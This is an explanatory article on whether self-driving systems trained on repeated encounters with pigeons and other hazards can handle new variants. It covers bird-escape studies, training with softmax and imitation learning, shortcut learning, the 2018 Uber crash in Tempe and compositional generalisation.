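# Generalisation to unseen objects in autonomous driving: can a car that has learned a hazard by repetition handle a new version of it?

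## What is the pigeon problem?

Generalisation to unseen objects is the ability of a self-driving system to behave correctly around things that were absent from the data it learned from. Such systems learn largely from recordings of streets and the cars, people and animals on them, often including the path a human driver took. The streets they drive later never match the recordings exactly. Pigeons are a useful example because a city car meets them all the time and no two groups stand alike. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used them in a 2019 essay in the magazine *Aeon*, as part of a wider argument about common sense. In her example, a human driver stops for a dog in the road but drives on into a flock of pigeons, expecting the birds to fly off. The essay may not be the earliest source of the example.

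The pigeon problem is whether thousands of encounters with pigeons prepare a car for the next one. The next group may be larger, stand somewhere else, belong to another species or refuse to leave. Repetition might teach the car only a habit that works when pigeons behave as usual. It might also teach something closer to what Mitchell's driver has, an expectation based on reasons, which the driver revises immediately on seeing a bird dragging a wing.

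### The basic terms

Engineers usually divide driving into jobs. Waymo, the robotaxi company that shares a parent with Google, gives one list in *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021): a fully autonomous system has to know where it is and where it is going, see what is happening around it, predict how other road users will move, plan what to do, and drive. Three of these jobs matter for pigeons. Perception identifies what is there, for instance that the grey shapes on the asphalt are eleven birds, 30 metres ahead in the car's lane. Prediction forecasts what they will do, for instance that all eleven will be in the air within two seconds. Planning chooses the car's path and speed, which here means holding 30 km/h, slowing down, steering round the birds or stopping.

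A category is a set of things that a system treats alike. "Bird" is a category if the system gives sparrows and geese the same label and then treats them the same way. Developers often fix the list of categories in advance. nuTonomy, a company that tested self-driving cars in Boston, released a public collection of driving scenes called nuScenes. According to its *Quarterly AV Testing Report* (2019), annotators drew three-dimensional boxes around objects of 23 classes, twice per second of recording, and noted attributes such as visibility, activity and pose. A list of 23 classes cannot include every species of bird, let alone a pigeon that cannot fly, so a system trained on these labels must learn any finer distinction some other way.

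A variant is a new version of a familiar hazard that differs from the training examples in at least one respect, such as a flock of forty pigeons when no recording contained more than twelve. Generalisation is correct behaviour on cases that were not in the training data. A working system therefore generalises every day, since no flock on the street is arranged exactly like a recorded one. The question is how much a variant can differ from the training examples and still be handled correctly.

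Statisticians describe how far a system's learning reaches in terms of a distribution, the mix of situations that a set of data comes from. If a company's recordings mostly show small groups of pigeons in daylight that leave as the car approaches, nine pigeons on a sunny morning are in-distribution for its system, even if those nine birds never appeared in a recording. Two hundred pigeons on a wet road at night are out-of-distribution. There is no sharp border between the two, and a scene that is otherwise ordinary can differ from the recordings in one important respect.

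Average scores can hide this. Suppose the birds stay put in one of every hundred recorded encounters. A system that always predicts they will leave is right 99 per cent of the time. On a street where somebody feeds the pigeons and they stay put half the time, the same system is right only 50 per cent of the time. A company can respond by keeping its cars in conditions like those they were trained on. BloombergQuint's *Self-Driving Cars Can Handle Neither Rain nor Sleet nor Snow* gave the difficulty of a Boston-like climate as the reason the earliest driverless cars would go mostly to sunny, dry cities resembling their test sites. That approach works for snow but helps much less with pigeons, which live in sunny cities too.

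### Four tasks

It helps to split the pigeon problem into four tasks: noticing the birds, knowing what they are, predicting what they will do, and acting well. The first two are both part of perception, but in practice a car can notice the birds without knowing what they are. The third task is part of prediction, and the fourth is part of planning.

A car can detect an object without recognising it, as when its sensors pick up a low lump on the road that fits none of its classes. It can also recognise an object without usefully predicting what it will do, if it labels every bird "bird" and makes the same forecast whether the bird is pecking at crumbs or lying on its side. Even with a correct forecast, the car still has to decide how hard to brake for a pigeon, which also depends on the surrounding traffic, such as a lorry close behind.

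The later tasks depend only partly on the earlier ones. A car that detects a lump and stops avoids the collision even if it has no information about birds, but it then has no good basis for ever driving on.

All four tasks came up when nuTonomy's cars met the gulls of Boston. The Drive's *NuTonomy's Self-Driving Taxis Are Adapting to Seagulls, Other Boston-Area Quirks* reported, citing the Boston Globe, that the company began with about 100 miles of driving in an industrial park. Jalopnik's *Fahckin' Seagulls Menace Boston's Self-Driving Cars* reprinted the Globe's account of the chief executive's explanation that one bird is often small enough for the car to ignore. A dozen gulls standing together looked to the system like one large object that it could not identify. The cars noticed the flock, but the change in number alone was enough to stop them from identifying it, even though they could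 pass the same kind of bird when it stood alone.

In its report to the city for the first quarter of 2017, nuTonomy (2017) later wrote that its cars had repeatedly met gulls on the road and in flight and now identified them correctly. The claim is a single sentence without figures, and it covers only recognition. A correctly identified gull could still stop a car by standing in the street, because nuTonomy's electric cars were too quiet to bother the local gulls. The engineers programmed the cars to creep forward slightly to startle the birds. This part of the story reached many readers through Quartz's *Seagulls*, which copied it word for word from Bloomberg and doesn't say how often the creeping worked.

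Engineers wrote the remedy by hand after seeing the cars get stuck, so it doesn't show that the cars learned anything about gulls from repetition. It also ties prediction to action, since what the gull does depends on what the car does. Part of what had changed was the car itself, and a forecast learned from recordings of noisy petrol engines may fail for a quiet vehicle on the same street with the same birds.

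### How the next group can differ

A new group of pigeons can differ from earlier groups in several ways, and each difference adds more difficulty to one of the four tasks than to the others.

| What is different | Task under most strain | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Knowing | A packed flock can merge into one large shape that resembles no bird. |
| Spacing | Acting | Scattered birds may leave no gap wide enough for the car, and some may leave while others remain. |
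| Species | Expecting | A gull or a goose may hold its ground where a pigeon would go. |
| Posture | Knowing | A bird that crouches, sleeps or spreads its wings has another outline, and the posture may be the only sign that it is hurt. |
| Light | Noticing | Grey birds on grey asphalt at dusk give a camera little contrast. |
| Birds that stay | Expecting | The usual forecast is wrong, and the car needs a plan for a road that does not clear. |
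| A child chasing them | Acting | The birds leave as usual, and the danger is the child who follows. |

A bird's response to a car can depend on its position and on the birds around it. *Social information affects Canada goose alert and escape responses to vehicle approach* deals with how geese respond to their flock-mates' behaviour as well as to the vehicle, so the same bird may need a different forecast alone than in a flock. The paper also recounts an observation of American crows feeding on carrion. Crows in the lane of an approaching vehicle flew or walked to the opposite lane, while crows already there stayed where they were. Recordings with crows only in the car's lane would fit two rules equally well, "crows leave when a car comes" and "crows leave the car's lane", but only the second would correctly predict that crows in the opposite lane would not leave. An animal's position can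 also keep a car from noticing it, as with the San Francisco cat that wandered under a Waymo before the car ran over it (Los Angeles Times, *Waymos are convenient, safe and increasingly obnoxious*, 2026).

The variant with the child is different because the flock has become a clue to something else. Driving on may be the worst choice available even if everything the car has learned about pigeons still holds. A driver who sees pigeons burst upwards from behind a parked van has a reason to slow down, even with no pigeon left in the road.

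These differences can also combine. If we count each of the seven only as present or absent, a group can be new in 127 ways (2^7, minus the one case in which nothing has changed). Most of the differences also vary in degree.

### Do the birds fly?

Mitchell's driver relies on the rule that pigeons will fly away. Biologists have tested this rule with real birds by measuring flight initiation distance, the distance between a threat and an animal when the animal starts to escape.

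In *Speed kills*, DeVault, Blackwell and colleagues (2015) put captive male brown-headed cowbirds, a small North American songbird, into a chamber where one wall was a television screen. The screen showed a pickup truck coming straight at them, filmed from the height of a bird on the road, at apparent speeds from 60 to 360 km/h. The birds watched in groups of three, and each group saw only one approach so that none could get used to it. Every group tried to escape. They started at a median distance of 28 metres, which did not change reliably with the truck's speed. Doubling the truck's width made no difference either.

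A bird that flees at a fixed distance has less time to escape a faster vehicle. If it starts when the vehicle is *d* metres away and travelling at *v* km/h, it has *d* / (0.2778 × *v*) seconds. With 28 metres, that is about 1.7 seconds at 60 km/h, 0.84 seconds at 120 and 0.67 seconds at 150. In a separate trial, DeVault and colleagues found that a cowbird needs 0.8 seconds to cover 3 metres, roughly the width of a lane, so above 120 km/h the birds generally left too late. Fleeing at 28 metres would leave time to spare on a city street, but the distance ranged from about 5 to 81 metres across the trials. The researchers warn that other species may behave differently and that the video was silent. Earlier outdoor tests with a real vehicle had given somewhat longer distances of around 36 metres.

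Two years later, much the same team studied rock pigeons, the common city pigeon. For *Can experience reduce collisions between birds and vehicles?*, DeVault, Seamans and colleagues (2017) bought 105 farm-raised birds that had never encountered traffic and split them into three groups. A truck drove within 2 metres of the cages 32 times over four weeks, passing one group at 60 km/h and another at 120 km/h. The third group heard the truck but never saw it. Afterwards, 30 birds from each group faced a virtual truck one at a time as it approached head-on at 120 or 240 km/h.

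Of the 90 pigeons, 83 (92 per cent) tried to get away before the truck arrived, but only one (about 1 per cent) started early enough, given the 0.96 seconds that a pigeon needs to cross a lane. The human rule equates "they will fly" with "they will be out of the way", and at ordinary street speeds a driver seldom learns the difference.

Experience made the birds take off later. When the truck approached at 120 km/h, pigeons that had never seen it pass took off when it was 13.5 metres away on average. The distance fell to 6.9 metres for pigeons that had watched it pass at 120 km/h, and to 5.9 metres for those trained at 60 km/h. DeVault and colleagues think the birds had learned to regard passing vehicles as harmless, but they don't claim to have proven habituation, because they did not measure the same bird repeatedly. City pigeons have watched far more than 32 cars go by. As a rough calculation,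 a bird that needs 0.96 seconds to get clear and starts when the car is 6.9 metres away escapes only if the car is doing less than about 26 km/h, against about 50 km/h for a bird that starts at 13.5 metres. The experiment tested nothing slower than 120 km/h, and engine noise may warn real pigeons earlier, so these figures don't predict what happens on a real street, but they suggest that the margin for escape may be smaller than drivers suppose.

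Results from real roads look more favourable to the birds. Legagneux and Ducatez (2013), in *European birds adjust their flight initiation distance to road speed limits*, used a moving car in western France to measure how far away birds took off. According to National Geographic (2013), Pierre Legagneux started a stopwatch when a bird took off, stopped it on passing the spot where the bird had stood, and calculated the distance from the car's speed. The Independent's *Birds observe speed limits on the roads* reports 134 measurements of 21 species, on roads with limits of 20, 50, 90 and 110 km/h, with the car driven at, under or over the limit. Birds took off at greater distances on roads with higher limits, but the car's speed had no significant effect.

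The birds seem to respond to the road rather than to the approaching vehicle. Legagneux suggested in National Geographic that they have come to associate particular stretches of road with particular risks. That would work when drivers keep to the speed limit, but not when someone drives at 90 in a 50 zone. Birds in the middle of the road also tended to leave earlier than birds at its edge, and heavier species earlier than small agile ones. Birds took off at shorter distances in spring and summer than in autumn and winter, according to a correction by Legagneux and Ducatez; the first published version had reversed the seasons.

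The French result and the pigeon experiment conflict on how experience affects birds' responses to vehicles. DeVault and colleagues suggest that pigeons may adapt differently from the species on the French roads, which were mainly crows, sparrows and blackbirds. Other research offers support for both sides. The goose paper cites a report that ferruginous hawks on quiet access roads flew earlier than hawks beside highways, which is consistent with habituation. A study of ducks, *Inefficacy of mallard flight responses to approaching vehicles*, accepts that the French birds may have adjusted to their surroundings, but lists rock pigeons and turkey vultures among the species that fail to adjust to a vehicle's speed. The stopwatch method also has a limit that matters for driving, because timing starts when a bird takes off and so birds that stay put are not measured.

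At city speeds, a driving system can reasonably start by guessing that the birds will fly, but it can't rely on this as a fixed rule. The distance at which they take off varies with species, road, season and the bird's history, and most of these factors can't be seen from the car. The system can check whether the birds have begun to move and keep its speed low enough to stop if they haven't.

### Acting well

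Birds may still block the road after they fly. During a Waymo ride on 5 January 2026, the car slowed and stopped for pigeons, which flew off and landed again further on. The forecast that they would fly was correct, but the road was still not clear, because a pigeon disturbed while feeding often goes only a few metres. The stop does not show whether the system classified the birds as pigeons, since a cautious car might stop in the same way for any small objects in its lane.

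Mitchell's driver would have carried on, while nuTonomy's cars would have crept forward. Which response is right depends partly on facts, such as the speed and the traffic behind, and partly on how much a pigeon's life is worth compared with a delay, which people disagree about.

A case in Tokyo shows how far the disagreement can go. According to SoraNews24's *The streets belong to the humans asserts Tokyo taxi driver after arrest* (2023), a taxi driver named Atsushi Ozawa was waiting at a red light in Shinjuku on 13 November 2023, with many pigeons in the intersection ahead. When the light turned green, he accelerated hard and killed one of them. Police arrested him on 3 December under a wildlife protection law. AFP's *Police arrest Japan taxi driver after running over pigeon* attributes the charge to a police spokesman and most of the details to Japanese media, including a speed of 60 km/h,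 a passer-by alarmed by the sound of the engine, and a veterinarian's post-mortem on the pigeon. The same media reported the driver's defence, "Roads belong to humans, so pigeons should have dodged out of the way." Jalopnik's *Taxi Driver Charged In Vehicular Pigeon Slaughter Incident In Tokyo*, based on a New York Times report, adds that the offence carries up to a year in prison and that the arrest restarted an argument in Japan over whether pigeons should have such protection.

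The arrest is weak evidence about ordinary driving. Police called the conduct "highly malicious" for a professional, and accelerating to 60 km/h into a flock is very different from rolling towards one and letting it scatter. But Ozawa's defence is similar to Mitchell's rule. Mitchell's driver predicts that the birds *will* move and can check this by watching them. Ozawa reportedly held that they *should* move, which puts the duty on the pigeons and leaves the driver nothing to check. A system trained to copy human drivers records only that the car kept going. From the recording alone, it cannot distinguish a driver who was watching for the birds to lift from one who did not care, and it cannot learn that killing a pigeon in Shinjuku can lead to arrest.

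## What does a network learn when it sees the same hazard many times?

A driving system learns from a recording, such as one of a car passing pigeons, only through training. Training adjusts a neural network, a very large formula with millions or billions of changeable numbers called weights. The network takes in an image as a grid of numbers and outputs other numbers, such as a score for each category or a path for the car. The weights start out random, so the first outputs are useless.

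To teach a network to recognise things, developers collect images and have people label them. During training, the network receives an image, say of a pigeon, and computes a score for every category on its list. One formula turns the scores into probabilities, and another, the loss, measures how badly those probabilities fit the label. The training program works out whether a small increase in each of the network's weights would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Engineers call this gradient descent. The program repeats these steps with the next images and usually goes through the whole collection more than once. Each full pass is an epoch.

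Xu, in *Deep Learning*, a lecture course at Georgia Tech, teaches gradient descent together with the usual choice for the two formulas. The softmax gives category *k* the probability

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

where zₖ is the score for category *k*, *n* is the number of categories, and exp(z) means 2.718… raised to the power z. The cross-entropy loss looks only at the probability that the network gave to the correct label:

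L = −ln(p of the correct label)

If the network gives "bird" a probability of 0.5 for a picture of a bird, the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.11 at a probability of 0.9 and to 0.01 at 0.99, and it reaches zero only at a probability of 1.

### A flock without a category

Image classification starts from a given set of possible labels, such as dog, cat, truck and plane (Stanford CS231n, *Image Classification* slides, 2025). The softmax divides 100 per cent of the probability among these labels, whatever the image contains. A network built this way is called a closed-set classifier, and it cannot output "none of these" unless somebody adds that option.

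Suppose a driving system has four categories: pedestrian, car, cyclist and background, the last for parts of the image that contain no object of interest. It receives a flock of pigeons and computes these invented scores:

| Category | Score (z) | exp(z) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1.2 | 3.32 | 23% |
| Car | 0.3 | 1.35 | 9% |
| Cyclist | 0.8 | 2.23 | 16% |
| Background | 2.0 | 7.39 | 52% |

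The probabilities add up to 100 per cent even though every answer is wrong. The most likely answer, background, would make the car treat the birds as empty road. The probabilities also don't measure how poorly the image fits the list. If we subtract 10 from all four scores, as might happen with an image that resembles nothing in the training data, the probabilities stay the same, because the softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Some detectors avoid this by scoring each category separately, so that all the scores can be low at once. Such a system still has no category for the flock, though another sensor may detect that something is there.

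Training this classifier on more images of pigeons would not fix it. If the annotators had no "bird" label, they left the pigeons unmarked, and training normally treats unmarked parts of an image as background. Each additional flock then raises the background score for pigeons, so the classifier mistakes them for background more consistently.

### Why repeats teach less each time

Suppose the developers add a bird category and train the network repeatedly on one photograph of a pigeon. With softmax and cross-entropy loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the correct category's score is p − 1, where p is the probability the network assigns to that category. The training signal is therefore strong when p is low and weakens as p approaches 1.

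A simple example has two categories, bird and background, with equal scores at the start. If each training step on a photograph of a bird moves the two scores directly by the size of the slope, which is a simplification, the probability of "bird" rises from 50 per cent to 73, 82, 87 and 90 per cent over four steps. The loss falls by 0.38, then 0.12, 0.05 and 0.03. A new photograph that closely resembles the first also changes the weights very little if the network already gives it a 99 per cent probability of being a bird. Most photographs of ordinary flocks in a large collection are like this.

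Repeated data still helps a model learn, and research on language models has tried to measure how much. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) rates a repeated piece of text on a scale where 0 is worthless and 1 is as good as new text. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves that in linear regression, a much simpler kind of model, the first few passes over the data help nearly as much as new data would. The benefit then levels off, but later for larger datasets. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) found that, with careful tuning, repetition matched training on about eight times as much unique text.

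These results all concern performance on held-out data of the same general kind as the training data. They don't imply that repetition helps with unfamiliar cases, and the training cycle gives a reason to doubt that it does. Changing the weights for one image also alters the output for every other image. The change usually helps with the same pigeon seen from slightly further left, because nearly the same features matter. For a pigeon lying on its side with one wing spread, it may help, do nothing or do harm. The loss doesn't show which, because the training program computes it only on the images it has.

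*Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (2026) compared more data with more varied data by testing robots in places absent from their training data. Adding recordings from the same training locations had a negligible effect on the robots' success, while adding new locations generally raised it. Robot navigation is a different task from reacting to birds in a car, but recordings of thousands of pigeons on the same few streets are also the less useful kind of data, because they repeat the same locations.

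### What varied examples teach a network to ignore

A network generalises partly through invariance, which means that its output stays the same when some feature of the input changes. A good classifier, for example, still recognises a pigeon in the rain or against a red wall. Networks acquire much of this invariance from examples in which the feature varies but the label stays the same. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* (2021) found that training tends to increase invariance to the kinds of change that occur among the training images.

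*Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) separated the number of examples from their variety. The researchers trained networks on images of handwritten Japanese characters, each rotated by a random angle. The most common character had 4,828 images and the rarest had five. They then rotated new images and measured how much the networks' output probabilities changed. The networks were much less sensitive to rotation for common characters than for rare ones, even though rotation works the same way for all of them.

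The rare characters had fewer originals as well as fewer rotations, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same number of originals for every character, varying only the number of rotated copies. The pattern remained. They also tried showing the rare characters more often later in training. This helped somewhat but left a clear gap, which they attribute to repeated images adding no new rotations.

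*Learning Online Visual Invariances for Novel Objects via Supervised and Self-Supervised Training* (2021) found, more hopefully, that networks trained on transformed images of as few as 50 objects could handle the same transformations in classes absent from their training. Learning to ignore the rotation of buses, for example, carried over to chairs. When picking the right object out of five, the networks were correct about 90 per cent of the time for most transformations and about 70 per cent for a change of viewpoint. But nearly every transformation needed its own training, so practice with rotation did not produce invariance to size. Perhaps invariance carries over well when training varies all its objects thoroughly, and poorly when most of the variety comes from a few common categories, as in Zhou's experiment.

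Ten thousand images of upright pigeons in changing light can therefore teach a network to ignore light, but they give it few examples of other postures. A network can also become too invariant. Ignoring posture helps it recognise an injured pigeon as a pigeon, but a network that predicts what the bird will do must take a dragging wing into account. If the recorded pigeons flew off whatever their posture, training does not push the predictor to use information about their wings.

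### Copying a driver

In imitation learning, nobody has to label the pigeons, because the driver's behaviour serves as the label. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) describes a small example built in a driving simulator. Twenty times per second, the recording pairs the sensor data with the throttle, brake and steering values of an expert, which is the simulator's autopilot. The network outputs its own three values, the loss measures how far they are from the expert's, and gradient descent adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss.

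The data was about 3.3 hours of driving, and the expert was braking in only 2 per cent of it. Kieto had collected a balanced set of left turns, right turns and straight runs, yet 89 per cent of the training examples showed straight driving, because a 30-second recording of a turn consists mostly of the road before and after it. The trained network drove for hours without a collision, but there was no other traffic on the road.

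*Learned urban driving* (2019), by the British self-driving company Wayve, described the extreme form of this imbalance. Wayve trained a car on 30 hours of human driving and found that, without correction for the imbalance, the car learns only the most common behaviour in the data, which is to drive straight ahead at the average speed. The company rebalanced the data so that different manoeuvres counted equally, then tested the car over 35 km on two urban routes that were not in the training set. Rebalancing works for behaviours that someone has identified and counted. Turns are easy to find in a recording because the steering wheel moves, but pigeons that stayed put are much harder to find, especially if the system has no label for them.

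A network can learn to "keep going" from repeated examples. Suppose a company has 1,000 recordings of drivers approaching pigeons at 30 km/h, and every time the birds flew away and the driver held that speed. A network that outputs 30 km/h whenever pigeons appear has zero loss on these recordings, so training has nothing left to correct. The loss does not depend on whether the drivers were watching the birds, because watching them did not change the recorded speed.

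Now suppose the birds stay put in 10 of the 1,000 recordings, and the driver stops each time. If the loss is the squared difference in speed and the network has not learned to tell those ten cases from the rest, it minimises the loss by predicting the average speed, 0.99 × 30 = 29.7 km/h. That is a reduction of only 1 per cent for birds that required a stop. To do better, the network needs a cue that separates the ten cases from the others. The right cue is that the birds are still standing when the car gets close, but any other feature that happens to separate the ten cases would lower the loss just as much.

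The calculation shows that copying the driver's speed does not by itself require a network to represent why pigeons get out of the way, but it does not prove that an imitating network cannot do so. Training the network to also forecast where each bird will be in two seconds encourages it to encode the birds' movement, and extra tasks of this sort are common. As early as 2019, Wayve trained its network to estimate distances and the motion of different parts of the scene as well as to drive.

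Copying human drivers has another weakness that matters around birds. *DriveDPO* (2025) points out that common imitation losses penalise going too far and stopping too early equally. If the driver stopped one metre short of a pigeon, a plan that stops three metres short and a plan that runs one metre past it have the same squared error, because each is two metres off.

Small errors can also accumulate. A network that drives slightly too fast reaches the birds in a situation the expert never recorded, which makes its next decision less reliable. Kieto cites a standard result that the extra error over *T* decisions can grow with *T*². A network that makes 20 decisions per second makes 1,200 in a minute of driving.

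According to *TerraTransfer* (2026), developers usually train a system to imitate human driving at large scale, then fine-tune it on selected examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the system tries out actions and receives scores for the results. A driving log contains only one path per scene and gives no information about how good other paths would have been. *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (Rao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by generating alternative paths, simulating each against the recorded traffic, and training the planner on the scores. A planner can learn from this that braking was also acceptable. It would not learn what happens when pigeons stay put, because birds in a replayed recording take off at the recorded moment whatever the simulated car does.

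### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) is the standard account. One of its examples is a network that identifies cows well on grass but fails when a cow stands on a beach, because it has learned to rely on the grass.

They also built a small example, in which a simple network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers put the shapes elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned positions rather than shapes. Both rules fitted the training pictures perfectly, so the data could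 not favour the intended one. The result also depended on the network's design, since a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, could not have used that shortcut.

A network could learn a similar shortcut for pigeons. Suppose that in a company's recordings, pigeons always flew away from wide roads and stayed put only in squares with café tables, where people feed them. The network could then predict which pigeons will stay by detecting the tables, and it would pass every test on similar recordings. But if somebody scatters bread on a wide road and the pigeons stay to eat it, the network will detect no tables and predict that the road will clear.

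A network can also use the car's own motion as a shortcut. If the human driver was already braking when a test scene starts, the falling speed largely indicates the correct response. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) replaced a planner's camera images with stored information from earlier drives at the same place. The planner still received its own speed, acceleration and route command, but nothing about the traffic ahead. It scored 91.1 on NAVSIM, a widely used driving test, compared with 93.7 for the original planner with cameras. Löwens and colleagues examined scenes where the planner without cameras stopped correctly for a crosswalk or a red light, and in most of them the car was already braking at the start.

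The score dropped far more on Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test in which the system's driving affects the situations it faces next. The experiment is therefore mainly a reason to interpret high NAVSIM scores cautiously. It does not show that the original planner ignores its cameras.

More data removes a shortcut only if it breaks the link between the misleading cue and the answer. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with a robot arm in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. They filmed one task from one camera position and a second task from another. When they asked for the second task from the first position, the robot often did the first task, because it had learned to use the viewpoint as its cue. It succeeded in 20 per cent of these trials. After the researchers added recordings of a third object, filmed from both positions, success rose to 75 per cent.

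They also give a formula for how closely a misleading cue and the correct task are linked, for the case of two sets of recordings that share neither cues nor tasks:

link = 4 / (C + 4)

Here *C* measures the total variety of cues and tasks within the two sets, in bits. If each set has one viewpoint and one task, *C* is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint fully identifies the task. If each has four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks, *C* is 8 and the link falls to one third. The formula assumes that cues and tasks vary independently within each set. When they don't, extra variety can make results worse. In a simulated test, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, and success on new combinations fell to zero.

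In the café-table example, recordings of pigeons that stay put on wide roads and pigeons that fly off near tables would help. Another ten thousand recordings of the original pattern would leave the shortcut intact. Geirhos and colleagues wrote more generally in 2020 that shortcut opportunities do not disappear just because a dataset grows by orders of magnitude. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still describes shortcut learning as an open challenge for driving systems that learn by imitation.

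### The crash in Tempe

A driving system can also depend on categories because its engineers designed it that way. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes a record of how the software labelled her as the car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h):

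| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
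| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software predicted her path incorrectly. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software predicted an object's path from its recorded movement and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of following that lane. An object labelled "other" was given no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its earlier positions, so each time it relabelled the woman, it ignored the positions that showed her walking steadily across the road.

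Even labelling her correctly as a pedestrian might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians a goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing elsewhere from a person's measured speed, but only while it kept labelling that person as a pedestrian, and it never labelled her as one.

The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, too late to avoid the collision within its braking limits. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to prevent false alarms, and the car hit her at 39 mph. Roughly calculated, a car doing 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop within the software's limits on how hard it can brake and how quickly the braking force can build up. The car was still doing about that speed, some 48 metres away, when the software first changed her label to "bicycle", so a correct forecast at that moment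 would have left just enough room to stop.

Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times by then. Their operators told the NTSB that they routinely met people crossing outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it. Yet the software still had no goal for such a person, so in this case repetition alone did not make the company's experience part of the software's forecast.

The crash is weaker evidence about learning. Engineers chose to discard the movement history and leave out the crossing goal, so neither fault shows what a network learns from repeated examples. The software was also only part of what went wrong. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had disabled the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during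 automated driving. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

Uber changed the software before it resumed road tests in December 2018. The new version kept an object's movement history when the label changed, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. When Uber replayed the sensor data from Tempe through a September 2018 version, the software labelled the woman correctly and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact. We therefore can't infer from a 2018 prototype how often current systems make the same mistake, particularly those that learn their forecasts from data instead of inferring an object's goal from its label.

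## Which changes to a familiar hazard break the learned response?

A new flock can differ from earlier ones in number, species, posture and many other features, and networks handle some of these changes far better than others. To find out which, researchers take something that a network handles well, change one feature and test the network again.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar poses

*Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an image classifier still recognises familiar traffic objects when their orientation and position change. The researchers made pictures from computer models of 30 objects, such as school buses, fire trucks and traffic lights, and gave them to Inception-v3, a Google classifier trained on 1.2 million photographs. It named 83 per cent of the objects correctly when they stood upright at ordinary distances, slightly more than it managed on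 real photographs. When the researchers rotated each object at random in three dimensions and moved it around the frame, only about 3 per cent of the answers were right for the median object. The results were similarly poor in bright, medium and dark lighting.

The network's wrong answers were often far from the truth. In *Neural Networks Easily Fooled by Common Objects Seen from New Angles*, an article for Adobe, which took part in the research, Kunz (2019) mentions vehicles that the network labelled as a bobsled, a punching bag and a parachute.

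The 97 per cent error rate is less serious for driving than it sounds, because most random rotations produce views that drivers almost never see, such as a bus standing on its front end. Distance also explains part of the failure, since the classifier did better when objects were close to the camera. Small rotations matter more on a street. A turn of 8 to 10 degrees from a pose that the network had classified correctly could be enough to produce a wrong label.

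Three quarters of the poses that fooled Inception-v3 also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection of photographs. This suggests that the problem lies more in the photographs than in one network, since people rarely photograph vehicles upside down. Alcorn and colleagues added the strange poses to the training data, but the network still did not handle strange poses well when they came from other objects of the same classes. Pictures of one injured pigeon might likewise do little to help a car recognise another, although 30 objects is a very small set to learn from.

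### Familiar features in new combinations

An injured pigeon need not have any feature that is new to the network. The network may have seen many pigeons, and many birds lying on the ground, but never a pigeon lying on the ground. Researchers call correct behaviour on new combinations of familiar features compositional generalisation. A small grid shows the problem:

| | Standing | Sitting | Lying with a wing spread |
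|---|---|---|---|
| Pigeon | In training data | In training data | Missing |
| Gull | Missing | In training data | In training data |
| Goose | In training data | Missing | In training data |

The network was trained on each bird in two postures and each posture in two birds. Whether it can also classify the three missing combinations depends on how it represents images. Before it computes its final scores, a network turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Suppose the embedding has only two numbers, and the network gives a sitting pigeon (2, 3), a sitting gull (6, 3) and a lying gull (6, 8). Going from gull to pigeon subtracts 4 from the first number, and going from sitting to lying adds 5 to the second. If the same steps hold for every combination, a lying pigeon gets (2, 8). A classifier that reads the species from the first number and the posture from the second will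 then classify the lying pigeon correctly, even though the training images included none.

A network doesn't have to work this way. It could classify the six familiar cells perfectly even if their positions in the embedding were unrelated to each other. It might then place a lying pigeon at (5, 4), close to the sitting gull, and the classifier would label it a sitting gull.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) proved in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that a model can get every combination of species and posture right after seeing each species and each posture in two combinations. This holds if every embedding is the sum of one part for the species and one for the posture, and these parts are sufficiently independent of each other. With ten kinds of bird and ten postures, 20 of the 100 combinations would be enough.

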